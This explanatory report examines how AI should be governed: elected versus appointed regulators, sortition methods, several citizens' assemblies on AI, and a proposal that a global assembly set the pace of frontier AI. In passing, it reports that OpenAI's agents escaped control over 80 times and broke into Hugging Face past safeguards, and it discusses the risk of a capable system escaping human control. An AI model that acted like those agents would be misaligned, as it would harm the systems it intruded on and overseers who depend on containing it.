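Even if this problem were solved and a fairly chosen electorate could vote on its AI overseers, elections might still make the overseers' decisions worse. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004) used a mathematical model to study when elections have this effect. They compared three ways to decide an issue: by a direct public vote, by an official who must stand for re-election, or by an official whom voters can't remove. They called the first official a politician and the second a judge, although the judge could equally be a regulator.

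In the model, the official knows which of two options is better for the public, while voters have only an initial opinion that is more likely to be right than wrong. Some officials share the public's interests and others don't, and voters can't tell directly which kind they have. Officials want their preferred policy adopted, but they also want to stay in office.

A simplified example shows how pandering arises. Suppose the public's first opinion is right 60% of the time, and 70 out of 100 officials share the public's interests and so prefer the better option, while the other 30 prefer the worse one. If all the officials followed their own preferences, 42 of the 70 who share the public's interests would choose the popular option and 28 the unpopular one. Of the 30 who don't, 12 would choose the popular option and 18 the unpopular one.

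Voters who see only these choices would reasonably conclude that 42 of the 54 officials who did the popular thing (78%) are on their side, compared with 28 of the 46 who did the unpopular thing (61%). A newcomer would have a 70% chance of being on their side, so voters do best to replace anyone who made an unpopular choice, even though most of the people they dismiss would have been right. An official who badly wants to keep the job can foresee this and will choose the popular option even when she knows it is wrong.

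If every official panders to win re-election, first-term decisions are right 60% of the time, the same as if the public decided alone. A secure official is right 70% of the time. Over two terms, with one decision in each, the secure official makes 1.4 right decisions on average. The panderer makes 1.3, because in her second term she has no election to win and follows her own preference, so she too is right 70% of the time.

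The comparison changes if voters always learn before the election whether the first decision was right. An official who wants to stay in office then has to get it right, even if she prefers the worse option. The first decision is always right, the second is right 70% of the time, and the average rises to 1.7 correct decisions out of two. If all officials instead care more about their preferred policy than about keeping the job, only 70% of first decisions are right, but voters keep the officials who chose well and replace the rest. The second decision is then right 91% of the time, and the average is 1.61. Elections beat secure tenure in both cases. The example assumes that officials try as hard in their last term as in their first, which studies of term-limited American governors give some reason to doubt.

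Voters don't always learn the result of an official's decision before the next election. If she cares only about re-election and knows that the popular option is wrong, she will choose correctly only if voters are more likely than not to learn the result in time. This is because the right choice gets her re-elected only if they learn the result by then, while pandering gets her re-elected only if they don't.

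Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who cannot be removed are most useful when the public is poorly informed, when becoming informed is hard, and when the results of decisions appear slowly. Technical decisions are therefore good candidates for judges or appointed regulators. But they also think that the most important decisions should go to elected officials or the public, and that such judges and regulators should have less discretion, since those who turn out to want the wrong things stay in office.

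Decisions about advanced AI can be both highly technical and extremely important, so these conclusions can conflict. The argument for secure experts also depends heavily on the assumption that 70% of them share the public's interests. If only 55% did, because many hoped for jobs at AI companies, the panderer's 60% would be better. The model also assumes that officials know the right answer. Experts disagree widely on some questions about AI, and protecting an official from voters is less valuable if she is guessing too.

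Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, compare the two kinds of official by their goals. A politician needs to do well enough to win the next election, while a bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to professional peers and future employers. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats are better suited to technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, especially when it is unclear who has that ability. In related work, they found that politicians have the advantage when the public's preferences may change, or when a policy creates losers whom the government should compensate.

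By this reasoning, a bureaucrat should measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and politicians should decide how to help workers whom AI replaces. But the bureaucrat's motive could cause trouble in AI, because evaluators' best-paying future employers are often the companies they supervise. An evaluator who wants to impress those companies may work hard on her tests but be slow to recommend stopping a release.

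### What happens when voters choose regulators

Some American states and cities elect officials to jobs that others fill by appointment, so economists can compare the results. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) studied the state commissions that regulate electricity prices. They expected elections to help consumers by avoiding the bundling of issues that also affected Bonta's race. Few people choose a governor for his views on electricity, but power companies care about little else, so a governor who appoints the regulators can please the companies without losing many votes. A separate election for regulators makes electricity the main issue.

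Using data from many states over several decades, Besley and Coate found that households paid less for electricity where voters elected the regulators. However, states rarely change how they select regulators, so the comparison is mostly between different states, and those that elect regulators may differ in other ways. Lower prices also may not always be good for consumers. An earlier study by John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found that power companies in states with elected regulators had worse credit ratings, which could make it more expensive to build plants that customers will need later.

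Georgia elects its utility commissioners, and in November 2025 voters removed two of them after a campaign about rising power bills, in which data centres' electricity demand was an issue. AI had affected a bill that households saw every month, but they had no comparable way to see how well a developer isolates its test models.

For a more technical job, the evidence favours appointment. In *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), Alexander Whalley studied city treasurers in California, who manage their cities' debt. Some cities held referendums on whether to switch from electing the treasurer to appointing one, and Whalley compared cities where the change passed with cities where it failed. This is a better test than comparing cities that had never considered the change. He estimated that appointing treasurers reduced borrowing costs by 13% to 23%. A city that paid $1 million a year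 in interest would save at least $130,000. Most voters would not notice, because few people can tell whether their city borrowed at a good rate.

Elected officials can also respond to some voters more than others. In *The Distributional Impact of Greater Responsiveness*, Michael Sances (2016) studied New York towns that switched from electing to appointing the assessors who value homes for property tax. He found that elected assessors favoured the owners of expensive homes, and that appointment made the tax fairer. One plausible reason is that wealthier homeowners vote more and watch their tax bills closely. An elected AI regulator might similarly listen most to the groups that follow AI policy, which include the companies, their investors and people with strong views about the technology.

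Research on judges gives the clearest evidence of pandering, because researchers can follow the same judge as an election approaches. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon's *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) examined more than 22,000 sentences for serious crimes in Pennsylvania during the 1990s. It found that judges became harsher as the vote on whether to keep them in office approached, and attributed at least 1,800 years of additional prison time to this effect. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman's *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013) found that sentences for serious crimes in Washington State were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning.

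Judges probably give longer sentences as their elections approach because a lenient sentence that goes wrong makes a damaging news story, while an unnecessarily long one attracts little attention. It is less likely that they are only giving voters the longer sentences they want, since the right sentence for a robbery can hardly depend on how many months remain before the judge's election.

*Professionals or Politicians* (Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner, 2010) compared elected and appointed judges on the highest courts of the American states. Appointed judges wrote opinions that courts in other states cited more often, which suggests higher quality. Elected judges wrote many more opinions, enough to make up for the small difference in quality, and they seemed no less independent. Which group looks better depends partly on what a researcher counts, and the same would be true of AI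 regulators. An elected regulator might finish more investigations while an appointed one produced more careful reports.

### Slow, technical and rare risks

Nobody has yet compared elected and appointed regulators of advanced AI, so these studies can only suggest what to expect. Elected officials seem to do well when ordinary people can easily see the results, as with electricity prices, and worse when quality is hard to see, as with municipal debt. Some harms from AI are easy to see. For example, parents may notice that a chatbot has given their child dangerous advice, and they will complain if a politician ignores them.

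The risk that a highly capable system escapes human control is much less visible. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 2% chance of disaster each year. Over a four-year term the chance is about 8%, so an official who wrongly approves the model will reach the next election without a disaster about 92% of the time. In the simplified example, she needed at least an even chance of exposure to resist pandering. Here the chance is far lower, so she will approve the model if voters want it. If voters feared a model that was safe, she would block it, and they might never learn about the medicines it could have helped to discover.

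Research on natural disasters suggests that this danger is real. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared American counties' votes in presidential elections with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet the paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters might reward preparation for an AI disaster even less, because most have lived through a flood or storm, or seen one on the news, but have no similar picture of an AI disaster.

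Electing a separate AI commissioner would solve the bundling problem, since voters could judge her on AI alone, but it would not make rare risks more visible. It might also produce an obscure race with low turnout, in which advertising by AI companies would have more influence than it did in Delaware. Appointing a commissioner for a single long term would protect her from this pressure. But people the public can remove would need to appoint her, and the law would need to define her task narrowly enough for others to notice if she neglected it.

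Elected officials can still help by making failures visible sooner. Disasters may be rare, but OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the public can judge such incidents before a disaster happens. An attorney general can find out that the company disclosed only 27 of them without knowing how to align a model. If courts make developers report these incidents promptly, voters will have better evidence about the officials who oversee AI, and those officials will gain less from pandering.

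## Citizens' assemblies on AI: how members are drawn and what they have produced

Members of a citizens' assembly don't face election, so they have no reason to pander to voters. But voters also can't remove them, and they serve for only a few weekends. Their advice deserves attention only if they resemble the population they come from and have learned enough to judge the question. Several governments and universities have held assemblies on AI, and the results give some evidence on both points.

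### Invitations and quotas

The lottery for an assembly has two stages because many people decline to serve. Organisers first write to thousands of people picked at random and ask who is willing to take part. They then draw members from the volunteers, using quotas for traits such as age, sex, education and region.

Sending letters at random is easy in the Nordic countries, which have central population registers. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) points out that British and American organisers have to use postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and non-English-speaking households. In Germany each municipality keeps its own register, and organisers must ask each one for access. The German organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities at a time and still give every resident the same chance of receiving one.

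In a country of about 80 million people, each resident should have a one in 4,000 chance of receiving a letter, so a village of 400 should receive a tenth of a letter on average. Organisers can achieve this by giving the village a one in 400 chance of being picked and sending it 40 letters if it is. Gölz and colleagues worked out how to do this for a whole country while keeping to the limit on municipalities.

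People who volunteer for an assembly differ from people who ignore the invitation. Suppose half the population has a degree, but eight of the ten volunteers do, and the organisers need a panel of four. A simple draw would give every volunteer a 40% chance of being selected, but one time in three it would produce a panel of four graduates. If the organisers require two graduates and two non-graduates, the panel matches the population's share of graduates, but both non-graduates are certain to serve, while each graduate has only a 25% chance.

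Organisers can't have both a balanced panel and equal chances of selection when some groups volunteer less than others. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for making the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

### Raising the lowest chances

When there is only one quota, organisers can make the lottery as fair as possible by giving everyone within a group the same chance. Several quotas make this harder. Suppose twelve people volunteer. Six women and two men have degrees, and two women and two men do not. A panel of four must have exactly two graduates and exactly two women. The organisers could always pick one person from each of the four groups, but each graduate woman would then have only a one-in-six chance, compared with one in two for everyone else.

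Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm looks for the lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, and then raises the next lowest as far as it can. In this example, it would pick one person from each group half of the time, and two graduate women and two non-graduate men the other half. Either selection meets both quotas, and nobody's chance would be below 25%.

| How the panel is drawn | Each graduate woman (6) | Each graduate man (2) | Each non-graduate woman (2) | Each non-graduate man (2) |
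|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one person from each group | 17% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest chance as high as possible | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 20% | 39% | 39% | 61% |

The drawback of the more equal lottery is that half of the time the panel contains no graduate men and no non-graduate women, although it is balanced by sex and by education. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, as in the last row of the table. The example has 64 such panels, and 48 of them include someone from each of the four groups. In tests on data from real assemblies, this method also made people's chances somewhat less equal but produced more varied combinations of traits.

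Making every valid panel equally likely also avoids a problem with the 2021 algorithm, which in practice gives only a few panels any chance of selection, so some volunteers are nearly always picked together. Variety in the possible panels seems more important than making volunteers' chances slightly more equal. A volunteer will hardly notice whether her chance was 20% or 25%, but who sits on the panel affects everyone who relies on its advice. Organisers had used the 2021 algorithm for more than 40 assemblies by the time Flanigan and colleagues published it, and it remains in wide use.

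### Public draws, false answers and dropouts

A lottery run inside a computer is hard for the public to trust. As a remedy, *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proposes drawing one panel from a list on which every panel is equally likely. The organisers could, for instance, publish a list of 1,000 numbered panels and draw one number in front of an audience. A volunteer who appeared on 250 of them would know that her chance of being selected was 25%.

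Volunteers may also lie about themselves. In the example with twelve volunteers, a graduate man who claimed to have no degree would raise his chance of selection under the 2021 algorithm from 25% to 50%. Organisers can ask for a diploma or proof of age, but they can't check someone's political views. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* that very high and very low chances give people a reason to lie, so they let organisers set a minimum and maximum chance. This could matter for an assembly with power over AI companies, which might encourage their employees to volunteer.

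Some members drop out after the draw, often just before the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education were more likely to drop out. Quotas are often meant to bring in these same groups.

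Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but they must choose them before they know who will be missing. Assos and colleagues use past dropout rates to improve that choice. If a third of members under 30 usually fail to appear, an assembly that needs ten of them should have fifteen ready. The calculation is harder in practice because one replacement may need to be young, rural and without a degree all at once.

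Their method assumes that people drop out independently. Gambhir and colleagues object that bad weather or a communication failure can keep many people away at once, and that the method often guarantees some volunteers a place. Their own algorithm guards against unexpected dropouts and keeps each volunteer's chance of being picked within limits. In tests on real data, too much protection against these dropouts usually did more harm than too little.

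None of these methods brings in people who never volunteer. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (Equality by Lot, 2021) makes this criticism, describing the pool of volunteers as usually very unrepresentative and doubting that quotas make up for it. Quotas can correct imbalances in the traits that organisers measure. But if people who find AI interesting volunteer more often at every age and level of education, the assembly will be unusually interested in AI even if it meets every quota. Estlund raised a similar worry about giving educated people extra votes.

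### French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers sent invitations to 7,000 random addresses supplied by Switzerland's statistical office. Of the people invited, 734 (10%) answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those (2.5% of everyone invited) offered to take part. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers.

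The organisers used a weighted draw, in which each volunteer's chance depended on targets for age, sex, education and political position. This brings the assembly close to the targets but doesn't guarantee an exact match. People with higher education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered but 7% of the volunteers, and the draw raised their share to only 8%. Eight of the 40 members came from Jura, the smallest French-speaking canton.

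The organisers thought the technical topic might have discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI. They had asked all questionnaire respondents for their views on AI, so they could have set a target for those views too, but their account of the draw doesn't include one. The members also tended to vote regularly, which suggests that the assembly attracted people who were already politically active.

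The assembly met for four days over two weekends. Members had considerable freedom within the subject of AI. They identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five and wrote proposals on each. In several of the 20 proposals, they called for new institutions, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force on cybercrime. They also wanted a label for work made by humans, a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

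Members heard from two national politicians and from Olga Baranova of CH++, a technology policy organisation. But the main expert was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center and one of the organisers. He introduced AI on the first day, including open models and Swiss initiatives, and spoke again on the second. The assembly later recommended secure funding for AI research, citing EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped build, as examples of what to fund.

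The members recommended money for their host, EPFL, after hearing mainly from its own professor. They may well have wanted this anyway, since 57% of respondents to the questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But that rating doesn't rule out that the one-sided evidence influenced them, because people can notice when a speaker pushes too hard without noticing that an argument is missing. The recommendation would be more convincing if members had also heard from someone who opposed public spending on AI.

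The proposals are general, probably because the schedule was short. Members spent much of the first weekend learning about AI and had one day at the end to write and approve the text. In their tax proposal, they didn't specify how officials would identify the jobs AI had destroyed or how high the tax should be. No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had to reply. The EPFL AI Center published the proposals and plans to promote them in later debates.

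### Snohomish County, Washington

Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 people and lies north of Seattle, asked an assembly how its government should use AI. County council members Nate Nehring and Jared Mead suggested the subject after news reports about local officials' use of chatbots. The council voted 3–1 to hold the assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, organised the assembly with money from five foundations.

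Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. It offered members $500 for about 40 hours of work, a rate below the state's minimum wage, and provided childcare. The organisers have said how many letters they sent but not how many people volunteered, so it is hard to tell how self-selected the pool was.

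Dropouts were a serious problem. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* recounts that the organisers put together a group of 40, but 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. Losing 11 of the 40 could undo much of the balance the quotas had created, especially if those who left resembled the dropouts in other American assemblies.

Even so, the assembly may have been more representative than a typical public consultation. Mackey Guenther, one of its facilitators, had previously collected public comments for a nearby city. He told KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) that older, retired homeowners often dominate such consultations, while younger working families are absent. The assembly's members included a social worker, a teacher, a software engineer and a police officer in training, and many had never been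 involved in local government.

The speakers included professors of law and information technology, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway who was in town at the time. No county employee spoke. Nehring had wanted the county's IT staff to take part, but the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for.

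Their objection seems right. In one discussion, members debated whether the county should stop using an AI system if its error rate exceeded 15%, or whether the limit should be 5%. The answer surely depends on the system. A wrong word in a training video does little harm, but a wrong prompt to someone answering an emergency call could lead to a death. County staff could have told members which errors their systems made and what happened as a result. If staff had then left the room, the assembly could have stayed independent.

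The organisers also limited the subject. In January, Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, had told The Herald that members would "start with a blank page". But Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres and told members to return to the topic. Youngblood replied that the facilitators had to focus on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers agreed to print them in an appendix.

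Members voted anonymously, and a proposal needed at least 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Members also wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they used AI to answer residents' emails, and residents to be able to appeal when an algorithm's result harmed them.

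The high threshold favoured proposals that few people disliked. Members rejected a recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It received 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. With so few voters, one member's absence could change the result.

One recommendation was to create a permanent "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, a member of the assembly, explained that the board would classify AI systems by risk and plan audits, since new issues would arise after the assembly finished. The members evidently concluded that an assembly meeting for three weekends couldn't do this continuing work.

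The assembly presented its report to the council on 8 July 2026. The council recognised its work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Council members told KNKX that they would consider making the recommendations law, and the plan was for the council to explain which ones it would and would not adopt. Like the French government after its climate convention, the council can pick the proposals it likes. A duty to give reasons would at least make it harder for the council to ignore the others quietly.

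### Belgium's panel and the AI Act

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and said it chose AI because the topic had become very prominent. Sixty randomly selected Belgians met over three weekends between February and April, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that runs public consultations, helped design the process and briefed the experts.

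The panel wrote nine key messages instead of a list of recommendations. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* calls them a citizens' vision of which developments in AI are desirable and which are not. The message on work, for example, was that AI should help people, not replace them. Such a broad vision lets ordinary people talk about the kind of society they want, but it is hard to check whether a government has followed it.

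Press Club Brussels reported a gap between the panel's concerns and the EU's AI Act, particularly on deepfakes and AI's effects on the environment. The Act does require people to label deepfakes, so the panel's complaint must have been that such rules did not go far enough. The complaint came too late to change the law. Negotiators had agreed on the main text in December 2023, before the panel first met, and EU governments gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024. The panel's results went to politicians and companies on 25 May, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*.

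The panel could still influence how governments applied the Act or what they did next. But for citizens to help decide what was in the law, Belgium would have needed to ask them at least a year earlier.

### Assemblies with a narrower question

Organisers can get more usable answers by asking about a specific choice. In 2019 two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, spent five days considering whether an AI system should prioritise accuracy or explaining its decisions when it can't fully do both. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. They thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy for recruiting staff and dealing with offenders.

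To answer this question, the jurors had to understand what people lose when a system is less accurate or can't explain itself, and decide which loss was worse in each case. They could do this without knowing how to build a model. Using two separate juries also gave a rough check on whether the result depended on who served. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on their conclusions in its guidance for organisations that use AI.

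Taiwan's digital ministry held a much larger online assembly in March 2024 on scam advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. According to Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, the ministry texted 200,000 random telephone numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered. The participants supported stronger duties for online platforms, such as checking who had paid for an advertisement. In July, Taiwan's parliament passed a law that included such duties.

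This is the clearest example of a government acting on an AI assembly's advice. But the government already wanted to deal with scams, so the assembly may have helped it choose and defend its measures more than it changed the government's mind. Timing also helped, because the ministry asked the public before parliament had settled the law.

### What people learn by deliberating

Members of the Snohomish assembly thought they had learned a lot. Hillary Moralez told KNKX that she had arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether but came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, the software engineer, began to give more weight to AI's social effects. Mead told Barrett and Greene that the members probably knew more about AI than the council members who would vote on their proposals.

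An AI expert who spoke to the assembly, Al Hleileh, was impressed that members asked who would be accountable if an algorithm made a mistake. These opinions are encouraging but not independent, because Mead had sponsored the assembly, and Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with Hleileh's company.

Surveys provide somewhat better evidence. At the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 of the 40 members answered a questionnaire, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. But the organisers reported no comparison with non-participants, so the survey can't show that deliberation caused the change. It also doesn't show that members became better informed, a particular concern because the host was an AI research centre. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs compared its panel's attitudes before and after the meetings and also gave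 members a test on AI, which comes closer to measuring competence.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed a more systematic method called the deliberative poll. Researchers survey a random sample, invite people from it to study and discuss the subject, and then survey them again. Ideally, they also put the same questions to a control group that doesn't deliberate. If the news changes people's opinions between the two surveys, the control group's answers will change too, and researchers can subtract that effect.

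*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five divisive issues. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many policies and came to dislike each other less. This is good evidence that such a weekend changes opinions, but it doesn't show that the new opinions are better. The comparison alone also can't show whether the reading, the experts or the conversation made the difference.

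An experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, separated some of these causes. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had half of the participants discuss the local airport first and the other half start with how towns should share tax revenue. The researchers surveyed people between the two discussions to compare those who had discussed a subject with those who had not yet. Discussion had more effect on views about tax revenue, which few people had thought about before, than on views about the airport, which many already cared about.

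AI may be more like shared tax revenue in this respect. Youngblood observed that AI had not yet divided Americans along party lines and that most people had no fixed opinion of it. Deliberation could therefore change people's views of AI more easily than their views of abortion or immigration. The organisers' choice of speakers also matters more, because people without a settled opinion are less able to resist a one-sided presentation.

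Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the largest deliberative poll on AI so far for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots drawing on a user's earlier conversations and behaving like humans, as long as users knew about it. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, not whether a company should release a model at all. Meta learned something useful about its customers but had no reason to expect the answers to stop it from doing anything it wanted.

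### Advice about values and oversight of a developer

Most of these assemblies advised on how people want to live with AI, such as whether a human should answer the telephone or whether artists should be able to keep their work out of training data. Ordinary people are well qualified to answer these questions because they will live with the results. Estlund's objection to rule by experts is another reason to ask them.

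Overseeing a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, is a different job. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone had to find out what the agents had done, why the safeguards had failed and whether OpenAI's account was complete. That meant obtaining and understanding records that the company did not want to release. Four days of introductory talks would not prepare most people to do this. An assembly that dissolves after its last weekend also can't check whether the company has kept its promises.

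In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants did not meet to deliberate. That November, the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 randomly selected people to events held around the British government's AI Safety Summit, and they called for citizens to have a role in governing AI. Neither consultation let participants inspect a company's systems or delay a release.

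None of the assemblies described here has overseen a frontier developer, and no other assembly is known to have done so. Their record therefore can't show whether randomly selected people would do it well, but it suggests they would be suited to weighing a new model's benefits against a measured risk of serious harm. The British juries made a similar judgment when they weighed accuracy against explanation, after experts had told them what they would lose by favouring either. To trust the risk measurement, an assembly's members would need to hear from advisers who didn't work for the developer, before the company released the model.

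## The proposal that a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to slow the race to build the most capable models, a much bigger job than any of these assemblies had. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was the minister behind Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements.

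Some people in the industry had already asked for a slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators lasting access to the company's systems. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the idea, but that Amodei's rivals did not help work out the details.

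### Why a race might need a witness

Landemore and Tang think that agreement among chief executives will not stop the race, because each company and each government fears that the others will carry on. They compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to catch a hare.

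Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It does best to slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Good evidence that the rival will slow down can therefore be enough reason for the company to slow down too, without a world authority to force either of them.

But suppose the company assigns a value of 12 to racing ahead while its rival slows down. Racing is then its best choice whatever the rival does, and no evidence will change that. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is one, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Donald Trump seems to see it differently. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A government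 that believes this would need to face some penalty for racing before it slowed down.

Even in a stag hunt, someone has to verify what each company is doing, and all sides have to believe whoever reports it. The evaluators could do this, but Landemore and Tang point out that the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. An assembly drawn by lot might be more credible, because nobody could have picked its members to favour one side.

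The proposal is more convincing as a way to judge evidence than to gather it. The members could judge the evidence fairly, but they would still depend on the evaluators to show it to them, and they couldn't discover a hidden training run by themselves. The pledges of access also came from two American companies, so an assembly would learn nothing from them about Chinese developers.

### Who would sit, who would convene them and what they could enforce

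A month earlier, Landemore had described a plan for a global assembly in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Landemore proposes three stages, because the best process would take years and there may not be time for it. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft within months and show where regions disagree. In the second, people would discuss the draft online. In the third, countries would hold assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

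The result would be a constitution for AI, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it for decades. She also thinks countries that refused to take part would risk exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. This threat would worry a country that imports its computing power much more than it would worry the United States.

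To set the pace of frontier AI, an assembly would have to decide repeatedly on questions such as whether a company should start training its next model in March, and companies would have to obey. A declaration that people must remain in control of AI doesn't settle such questions. *How to Make AI*, from the nonprofit One Project, goes further and calls for assemblies with authority to set binding goals and limits.

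Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the concluding assembly, partly so that technology companies don't end up owning a process they started. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had earlier proposed that the UN commission the assembly and that separate groups of stakeholders design and run it, with former members later helping to govern it. This would make it harder for any one government to control the agenda.

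UN involvement wouldn't make the assembly fully independent, because the UN belongs to its member governments and needs their money. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, which can only give advice, so it would be unlikely to welcome an assembly with power over American companies. Governments could also interfere with recruitment. Algerian officials arranged to screen applicants for the scientific panel, and a government that wanted to control its citizens' seats in an assembly could screen volunteers in a similar way.

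The distribution of seats might cause trouble. If a global assembly had 100 members in proportion to population, each would represent about 82 million people. India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four. Switzerland would have a one in nine chance of getting a seat. This distribution would be fair to individuals, but it would give 4% of the votes to the country with most of the leading developers. If organisers gave Americans more seats to win their government's support, they could no longer say that the assembly mirrored the world's population.

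The companies' role in the first stage is another weakness. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. Models that summarise humanity's answers could skew them towards these values. She also accepts that chatbot users may not be representative, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. That correction often took more than a century, so it is a poor precedent for a plan designed to work quickly.

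### A standing British assembly and other plans

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a more modest idea, a university report's recommendation that the British government set up a permanent, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI and society with a continuing role in decisions. The recommendation came from a one-day event for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The organisers called the event a stakeholder assembly, so it shows that some people who already work on such questions want a lottery-chosen body, but it is weak evidence of what a random sample of Britons would want.

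A standing assembly could return to a question as the technology changed. If its members were replaced a few at a time, some would always be experienced. Parliament could grant and revoke its legal powers, so voters would keep some control. But British law applies only to companies that do business in Britain. If the assembly were much stricter than regulators in other countries, it might delay a model's release in Britain without slowing its development in California.

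After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned, Landemore and Tasioulas argued in *We need to democratize AI* that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. According to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, they suggested that an assembly drawn from around the world could replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them. Because a board can direct its company, the assembly could have real power without a treaty, though not over the company's competitors.

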